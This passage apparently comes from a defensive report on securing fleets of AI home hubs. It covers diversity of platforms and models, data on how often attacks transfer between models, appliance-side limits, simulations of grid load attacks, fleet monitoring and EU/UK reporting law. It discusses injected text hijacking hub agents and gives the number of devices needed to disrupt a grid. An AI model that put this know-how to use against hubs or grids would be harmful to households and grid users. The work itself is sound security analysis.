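Operating systems provide the longest record of how often different products share a flaw. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 operating systems. According to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018), the study covered 2,270 vulnerabilities over 18 years and found large potential security gains from combining systems. The best group of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003.

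That study concerned systems that run the same service on several computers, so that if an attacker takes over one, the others can keep the service running. A home usually has only one hub, and its resident gains nothing directly from a neighbour having a different model. The results are more useful to an operator or insurer with many sites. They also show that the choice of platforms matters, because some pairs share far more flaws than others.

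An assessor can compare two products with a similarity measure from *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018), a paper on industrial networks. The measure divides the number of known flaws the products share by the total number found in either. If two hubs have 100 known flaws between them and ten are in both, their similarity is 10%. The result would mean very little for a new hub with three published flaws. A low score could also mean that nobody has checked whether one product's flaws are in the other.

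Programs developed separately can still have the same mistakes. In N-version programming, isolated teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer given by the majority of versions. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman report that experiments showed some improvement, but the versions did not fail independently.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman also borrowed a measure of diversity from ecology, the effective number of species. For platforms with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

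D = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four platforms with 25% each give D = 4. Two platforms with shares of 75% and 25% give D = 1.75. For desktop operating systems in June 2013, when Windows had 91.5% of the market, D was 1.39. It rose to 3.97 when the researchers treated every version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux as unrelated. They think the true figure is closer to the lower one because the versions share so much code. Similarly, a fleet can look diverse or uniform depending on whether the assessor counts models, brands or components.

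The measure can also mislead when the main concern is the worst loss. Suppose one operator has 10,000 hubs split equally between two platforms, so D = 2. Another has 7,000 on one platform and 1,000 on each of three others, so D = 2.6. The second fleet scores as more diverse, but a single flaw could compromise 7,000 of its hubs, compared with 5,000 in the first. An assessor should therefore report the largest share alongside the effective number.

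### Correlated errors between language models

A maker could run different language models on different hubs so that the same injected text wouldn't work on all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. The models are probably less alike than these gaps suggest, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

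Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A maker that picks the two best models may therefore get less diversity than it expects. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so brand names are an unreliable guide to what models share, as they are for hardware.

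Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But part of the correlation comes from the questions. If an event is unpredictable and every model gives it a 50% chance, they will all make the same error whatever the outcome. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

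Neither study tested attacks, and makers have since replaced many of the models involved. The direct evidence comes from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones. Adding a weaker second model may therefore give an attacker an easier target without protecting the stronger one.

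The choice of model may matter more than the number of models. The lowest and highest attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues recorded for any model were 0.5% and 8.5%. At those rates, a message sent to 10,000 hubs would take over 50 if all of them used the better model, but 450 if half used each. The rates for a finished attack would be different, but a mixture does worse than the better model alone whenever the second model is much easier to attack.

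### The choice for 10,000 hubs

Suppose an operator has 10,000 hubs on one platform, with a 1% chance each year that a flaw lets an attacker take over every hub on it. The expected loss is 100 hubs a year. If the operator splits the hubs equally between four independent platforms, each with the same 1% chance, the expected loss is still 4 × 0.01 × 2,500 = 100. The chance of losing any hubs in a given year rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%, but each flaw exposes only 2,500 hubs.

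The table adds two complications. In one, staff have too many products to maintain, which doubles each platform's risk to 2%. In the other, all four platforms share a component that has a 0.5% chance of a flaw affecting every hub. The last column measures lost service, assuming repair crews can restore 50 hubs a week and each flaw strikes separately.

| Arrangement | Average hubs lost per year | Chance of any loss in a year | Most hubs one flaw can take | Average hub-weeks lost per year |
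|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, 1% | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Four independent platforms, 1% each | 100 | 3.9% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Four platforms with stretched staff, 2% each | 200 | 7.8% | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Four platforms, 1% each, plus a shared component, 0.5% | 150 | 4.4% | 10,000 | 7,500 |

Four platforms with stretched staff lose twice as many hubs as one platform but half as much service, because repair queues are shorter when fewer hubs fail together. This advantage depends on crews that can repair all four platforms. If each platform has its own specialists, only a quarter of the crews can restore the 2,500 failed hubs, and the rest are idle. With a 1% chance for each platform, the average loss then returns to 10,000 hub-weeks a year, the same as with a single platform.

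Households and insurers may prefer different rows. A household on the stretched platforms has a 2% chance of losing its hub each year instead of 1%, so it is worse off unless the shorter repair queue makes up for that. With the €500 claims from the earlier example, an insurer's average cost would double to €100,000 a year. But the reserve it needs to cover claims in all but the worst year in 200 would fall from €5 million to €1.25 million, because two platforms are so unlikely to be lost in the same year.

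The shared component makes it possible again to lose all 10,000 hubs. Having four platforms still helps, because a single platform with the same component would have about a 1.5% yearly chance of a total loss, compared with 0.5% for the four. Removing or replacing the component on some of the platforms would do more to prevent a total loss than adding a fifth platform that also contains it.

### A decision rule

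The operator should first ask whether ten hubs failing together cause more harm than ten failing separately. If they don't, running several platforms can't reduce the average harm unless each is safer than the single platform would be. In that case, central upkeep is the better investment.

If simultaneous failures do cause more harm, as in the repair example, using n equal, independent platforms reduces lost service as long as each platform's chance of failure is less than n times that of the single platform. This assumes that crews can repair all of them. If stretched staff double each platform's chance of failure, two platforms lose as much service as one, and four lose half as much. But staff maintaining four products may make more mistakes than staff maintaining two.

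The operator should compare this with what the same money could achieve on one platform. If a central team cut the single platform's yearly chance from 1% to 0.25%, the average loss of service would fall to 2,500 hub-weeks, the same as with four independent platforms at 1% each. The average number of hubs lost would also fall, from 100 to 25. Such a cut is often realistic when hubs have old software, factory passwords or login pages open to the internet. ICA's centrally managed stores appear to have suffered lighter damage, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

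Diversity is more valuable when the owner can't accept losing everything even once in 400 years, as could still happen in that example. A blood service, for instance, might put two makes of hub in separate cold stores, so staff can move the blood if one make fails. A supermarket chain could give neighbouring branches different makes for the same reason. Rosenzweig recommends that national-security agencies buy communications software from more than one provider, despite the loss of efficiency. In each case, the platforms need separate components, back ends and administrator logins, and enough trained staff to maintain them.

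A second platform or better patching won't help much if the main danger is one that neither addresses, such as a contractor's login that opens every site or an attack that works on every available model. The operator then has to remove the shared access or restrict what a compromised hub can do.

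## Limiting the damage and watching the fleet

Attackers will eventually take over some hubs in a large fleet, however well the maker tests and patches them. The damage then depends on what those hubs can still do, and a limit helps only if the hub itself can't remove it.

### Limits outside the hub's control

| Limit | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cut-out, such as a fuse that melts when a heater overheats | A part in every appliance, and often a technician's visit after it trips | It covers one danger only, and people bypass a cut-out that trips too often |
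| Allowed range for commands, enforced by the appliance | Owners must make unusual settings by hand | The hub can replace the appliance's software, or a setting within the range still does harm |
| Separate keys for each hub | A factory process for creating keys and a way to replace them | An intruder in the back end can command every hub anyway |
| Separate network for the equipment | Setup work, and some features stop working | Someone connects the two networks, often for maintenance |
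| Narrow permissions for the agent | The agent can do less in one request | One part of the agent passes the attacker's text to a part with more permissions |
| Human approval for dangerous actions | Interruptions and delay | People approve without reading, or the hub shows them a false description |

Limits inside the appliance are the most dependable because they work regardless of who sends the command. ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* reports that, after the November attacks on refrigeration controllers, Patrick Lamplmair of the security company Tributech argued that equipment should check every setting against physical limits before applying it. Adding such limits to installed equipment is slow. Sabcobel, which runs refrigeration systems for Delhaize supermarkets in Belgium, began protecting its customers' units after the French attack, but the units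 needed physical modifications, and attackers reached Delhaize stores three weeks later.

Monitoring software can't replace a limit built into the appliance, because some equipment reacts too quickly. The software could stop a slow device such as a door lock, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that a solid-state relay (an electronic switch) acts in less than five milliseconds. A heater with such a switch would be on before the software detected the command.

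Separate keys work best when each hub also signs its commands, so that appliances can reject forged commands like the ones Zhan and colleagues sent in their test home. A signature shows which hub sent a command, but a compromised hub can still sign a harmful one, so each appliance also needs its own limits.

A single router can undo the separation between two networks. In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant in Poland, all of which used ordinary industrial equipment. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, spent over three months investigating a related attack on a second heat and power plant and found that it involved a private mobile network. Its *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a wind farm router that connected this private network to a local network whose firewall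 the attackers controlled. The router met the grid company's requirements, but those didn't cover its administrative login page. An operator should therefore find every device connected to both networks.

Attackers in Poland also used default passwords. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, American officials advised operators to change these immediately and to require suppliers and installers to enforce password changes in future. For a fleet of AI hubs, the installer's contract should include this requirement.

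Requiring human approval can limit how many homes an attacker harms with one exploit. Suppose an attacker makes 50,000 hubs request permission to unlock the front door at 3 am. Most residents are asleep or suspicious, so if 2% approve without reading, the attacker opens 1,000 doors instead of 50,000. The approval message must reach the resident by a route the hub doesn't control, such as the lock's own app, and describe the command the lock received. Requests should also be rare, because a household that approves ten lighting changes a day will soon approve any request automatically.

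### A heater that refuses high settings

Take a 3 kW electric heater in a flat that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside air. The highest temperature the heater can maintain is:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heater power ÷ heat loss per degree

When it is 5°C outside, the heater can warm the flat to 5 + 3,000 ÷ 100 = 35°C. A hijacked hub could hold it there all night, which could be dangerous for a baby or a frail person. If the heater's own controller rejects any setting above 25°C, the flat warms only from its usual 18°C to 25°C. Maintaining 25°C takes 2 kW instead of 1.3 kW, so over eight hours the heater uses an extra 5.6 kWh, which costs the owner about €1.70 at €0.30 per kWh.

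The limit fails if the hub can install new software on the heater, so the heater should accept only updates signed by its maker. The heater also needs a lower limit, because an attacker could switch the heating off during a frost. Its controller could refuse settings below 7°C and keep its last safe setting if the hub stops responding. An owner who wants 28°C should have to press a button on the heater itself.

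Even with these limits, 50,000 hijacked hubs could switch on all the heaters at the same moment. If the heaters normally average 1.3 kW each, they draw 65 MW together. Running them all at full power would raise demand by 85 MW, to 150 MW, until the flats reached 25°C. No heater would endanger its own household, but the sudden increase would affect everyone on the same grid.

### Why the grid reacts to simultaneous demand

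Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. When demand jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise output within seconds, drawing on reserves that the operator keeps in case a large power station fails. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid (load shedding). A small attack therefore has almost no effect, but one that exceeds the reserves can cut off power even to people who don't own a hub.

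In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks on this balance through connected air conditioners, water heaters and other high-wattage appliances. They note that home assistants such as Amazon Echo and Google Home can also control groups of these appliances. They assume that the attacker has already taken over the devices.

A sudden 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a small model of the grid in western North America. An attacker would need to switch on about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters to cause that rise. Those numbers are low because the model has only nine buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of just 1%, or about 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 lines to fail in succession and cut off 86% of the load. An attacker could also do harm without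 causing a blackout. A 5% rise at peak hours increased the cost of generation by 20%, because the operator had to buy expensive reserve power.

### The 2019 reply

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. They included load shedding, which the 2018 frequency simulation had left out. They also added a realistic delay before overloaded lines disconnect, since a line can run somewhat over its limit for a while.

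| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise (823 MW) | 822,000 | No protection equipment needed to act |
| 10% rise (8,227 MW) | Over 8 million | Relays disconnected 5% of the load, and no line failures followed |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays disconnected load in three stages, up to 25%, and parts of the grid ran at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, and the frequency then settled |

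The grid didn't collapse in any of these cases. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model didn't meet the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one generator or line. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW.

The reply is the better guide to whether a large grid would suffer a total blackout, because its model includes the equipment that would prevent one. But customers still lose power when relays disconnect them, and a grid split into separate regions is more vulnerable to the next fault. Huang and colleagues assumed that the hijacked appliances were evenly spread and that the protection equipment worked as intended. They had to keep the grid's identity confidential, so other researchers can't check the model.

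### What newer simulations add

In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) used a public model of Great Britain's grid, with total demand of about 40 GW. They increased demand in a zone near London until load shedding began. Without fast-reacting batteries, this took an increase of 1,027 MW, or 2.6% of national demand. With 500 MW of these batteries, it took 1,541 MW.

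In the heater example, each hijacked home adds 1.7 kW on average, so an attacker would need about 604,000 homes to add 1,027 MW and about 906,000 to add 1,541 MW. The fleet of 50,000 could add only 8% of the lower figure. Hijacking a fleet of that size is unlikely to cause load shedding across Britain, although hijacking a brand with a million heated homes might. The model only approximates today's grid, because it is based on plans published in 2013 and assumes that every large generator resists changes in frequency equally well.

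Home solar panels may give an attacker more influence per device, because their inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, can affect voltage directly as well as supply power. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) found 66,379 solar devices open to the internet, of which at least 11,826 appeared from their version numbers to have known vulnerabilities. These devices have no AI agent, but a hub that manages a home's solar power could send commands to similar equipment.

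The researchers then checked the exposed devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu by hand and added them to a model of its grid. The vulnerable devices could supply 41.1 MW, less than 4% of the island's peak demand of 1,100 MW. An attacker who controlled all of these devices could push the voltage at any of the 37 buses below the acceptable range, and at 18 buses to more than 20% below normal. (The paper's introduction describes the 18 as more than 10% below.) Voltages this low can damage motors. The attacker could also overload six of the 89 lines, which operators might have to disconnect.

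These are worst cases. The simulation found the most damaging attack on each bus or line separately, so a single attack would not necessarily push all 18 voltages down at once. An attacker controlling less than 40% of the devices' capacity couldn't push any voltage below the limit, so taking some devices off the internet would help considerably. According to the paper, attacks on solar equipment need far fewer devices than attacks on appliances. This is partly because Oahu's grid is small and its 571 vulnerable devices average about 72 kW each, compared with 1 kW for an air conditioner.

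No real attack of this kind has yet caused a blackout. The attackers in Poland cut communication between at least 30 wind and solar farms and the grid companies, but did not affect electricity generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

Grid operators can prepare by running generators so that a sudden change in demand won't overload any line, or by checking in advance that they could clear any overload quickly. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* presents methods for both. Appliance makers can help more cheaply. If each heater waits a random time of up to ten minutes before obeying a remote command to switch on, the 85 MW jump becomes a rise of about 8.5 MW a minute. Total demand still increases, but the operator has time to respond. The delay has to be built into the heater, because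 an attacker who controls the hub could remove a delay set there.

### What the maker can see and a household can't

A shopkeeper with a warm freezer will usually suspect that the freezer is broken. One French shop noticed nothing for about five hours. In the November wave, Delhaize managers received text messages about rising temperatures at around 4 am, about two hours after the attack apparently began. The messages could help managers save stock, but they didn't show that other shops had the same problem.

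Head offices may not see the pattern either. The Colruyt Group said its five affected Spar shops belonged to independent owners with their own refrigeration systems and different suppliers, according to TechCentral.ie. At least half a dozen refrigeration systems at American military sites had unexplained outages in August, two months before the attack in France. Investigators had not said whether the cases were related, but a maker with records from all the sites could have compared the commands. A grid operator can see demand jump but can't easily tell which appliances caused it.

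Suppose that in an ordinary hour, ten of a maker's 50,000 hubs receive an unusual command, such as turning the heating to maximum. Each household sees this about once every seven months and has no reason for concern. If an attacker sends the command to 200 homes in an hour, each of those households still sees only one odd command, but the maker sees 210 instead of the usual ten.

The maker could set an alarm at 25 such commands in an hour. If the commands occur independently, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once every two and a half years. But harmless events can also affect many homes at once, so the maker needs to check the cause of each alarm.

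| Signal | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same unusual command at many sites | Cold weather, a public holiday or a new feature | The weather, recent software releases and where the commands came from |
| A burst of new logins, or one account at many sites | A contractor setting up a new building | The contractor's schedule, confirmed by telephone |
| Many hubs stop reporting | A power cut or a fault at an internet provider | Whether the silent hubs share a provider, an area or a software version |

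For example, if 2% of the fleet is normally offline, the maker expects 1,000 silent hubs. If the number rises to 3,000 and nearly all the extra hubs use one internet provider, that provider probably has a fault. If the extra hubs are spread across every provider but all run the same software version, the maker should investigate the hubs, because an attacker may have silenced them.

Hijacked hubs can also keep sending reports that everything is normal, just as Claroty's refrigerator showed a normal temperature while it warmed up. Large sites should therefore have a separate thermometer or electricity meter that doesn't report through the hub. The maker can't monitor hubs that owners run entirely at home unless those owners agree to send reports.

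### False alarms and privacy

Looking for attacks one hub at a time produces too many false alarms. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of hubs each day, a fleet of 50,000 produces 50 false alarms daily. If attackers have taken over five hubs and the software catches all of them, only five of the 55 alarms are real. Staff who investigate ten false alarms for every real one will start to ignore alarms. Counting how many hubs across the fleet report the same event reduces this problem, but can miss an attack on a handful of homes.

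The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Asking a contractor to confirm a login takes a phone call, but blocking all remote heating commands could leave thousands of people cold. A reasonable rule is to delay suspicious commands automatically and require a person to approve any action that stops equipment from working.

Fleet records are also sensitive. A log of every lock and heater command shows when people sleep, leave for work and go on holiday, so a thief who obtained it would know which homes were empty. The maker could instead have each hub report only that it received an unusual type of command in a given hour, along with its software version and region. The maker would delete these reports after a few weeks.

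To protect residents further, each hub could give the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, so that no single report proves anything about a household. The maker can correct for this across the fleet, but the estimated total for 50,000 hubs would have a standard deviation of about 194. An attack on 1,000 hubs would stand out, while one on 200 could look like ordinary variation. An operator of shops or factories has less reason to accept this loss of precision, because its records reveal much less about anyone's private life.

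### The order of response

When an alarm turns out to be real, the maker should first stop the spread. It can block the dangerous type of command in the back end, cancel stolen tokens, and pause updates and add-on installations until it knows they are clean. Switching off the whole back end is a last resort, since some homes may depend on it for heating. Owners who run their hubs locally need separate instructions.

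The next step is to make the equipment safe. A freezer should keep cooling, a lock should stay closed from outside but open from inside, and a heater should keep the pipes from freezing. If equipment is already dangerous, as when cold rooms in France were heating up, this can't wait until the spread has stopped. Makers and large operators should decide in advance who will stop the spread and assign different people to make the equipment safe.

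Before restoring service, staff should copy the logs, close the attackers' way in and replace the keys and passwords. They should then reconnect hubs in groups, starting with the homes of people who depend on the equipment for their health. If staff reconnected 50,000 cold flats at once, their 3 kW heaters would add 150 MW of demand, the same kind of surge as an attack would cause. Groups of 5,000 would add 15 MW each.

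Notification can't wait until the repairs are complete, even though it comes last in this order. The maker should tell owners what to do, and warn installers and other brands that use the affected component. If high-wattage appliances are involved, it should also call the grid operator. EU law requires the first report to the authorities within a day.

### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using and severe security incidents in products sold in the EU. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these deadlines:

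| | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability that attackers are using | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Severe incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The first two deadlines run from when the maker becomes aware of the problem. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, that means being reasonably certain of it after a prompt initial assessment. An intrusion into the service that distributes updates would count as a severe incident. If nobody appears to have exploited a flaw, its seriousness alone does not require a report.

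The maker files the report on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must choose the right national response team to receive it. A report to the wrong team may be invalid. The maker should register and choose the team before an incident, because 24 hours leaves little time to do so. The maker must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

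The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products securely and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that a cloud service for controlling a smart-home device counts as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it. This should include the back ends of most AI hubs. It is less clear whether a language model that the maker rents from another company counts. The act does not cover free, open-source software that nobody earns money from, or some products with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars.

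Older products are the largest gap. Those on the market before 11 December 2027 are covered by the reporting duty but exempt from the other duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The attack on French refrigeration came exactly one month after the reporting duty began. Makers would have had to report an exploited flaw even in an old controller, but the act would not have required them to fix a model they no longer supported.

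The act also places the reporting duty on makers, so a contractor who gives 60 buildings the same password has no such duty. National authorities will enforce the rules on makers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. A five-year minimum may be too short for a hub that controls a boiler or a freezer for 15 years.

### Britain, the United States and makers that have closed

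Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. It bans shared factory passwords, so each product must have its own password or let the owner set one. Makers must also say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. They choose that period themselves, so a hub with one year of updates can be legal if the maker states that period clearly. The act doesn't require makers to replace older products already in homes, and it doesn't cover equipment sold only to factories.

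Maksud and Lakshminarayana report that Britain may also regulate companies that control large amounts of electricity demand, and their thresholds could help decide which companies to include. But a rule based on each company's size could miss the risk hidden in a platform that several companies share. If three hub brands each controlled 400 MW, all three would fall below a 500 MW limit, but one flaw in their shared platform would expose 1,200 MW.

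The United States has a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for wireless consumer products that meet security standards. The Federal Communications Commission approved the scheme in March 2024, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025. Buyers should check that the scheme is operating before requiring the label. Even if it were operating, the scheme would not require anyone to fix unlabelled hubs, and it excludes industrial equipment.

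None of these laws can get a patch from a company that no longer exists. From December 2027, the EU act will require a maker that is closing to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. That gives owners time to plan, but nobody will maintain their hubs, and the back end may be about to shut down. Large buyers can use the purchase contract to require equipment that works safely without the hub. The contract can also require the maker to deposit its source code and update-signing keys with a third party, which would release them to a successor if the maker closed.
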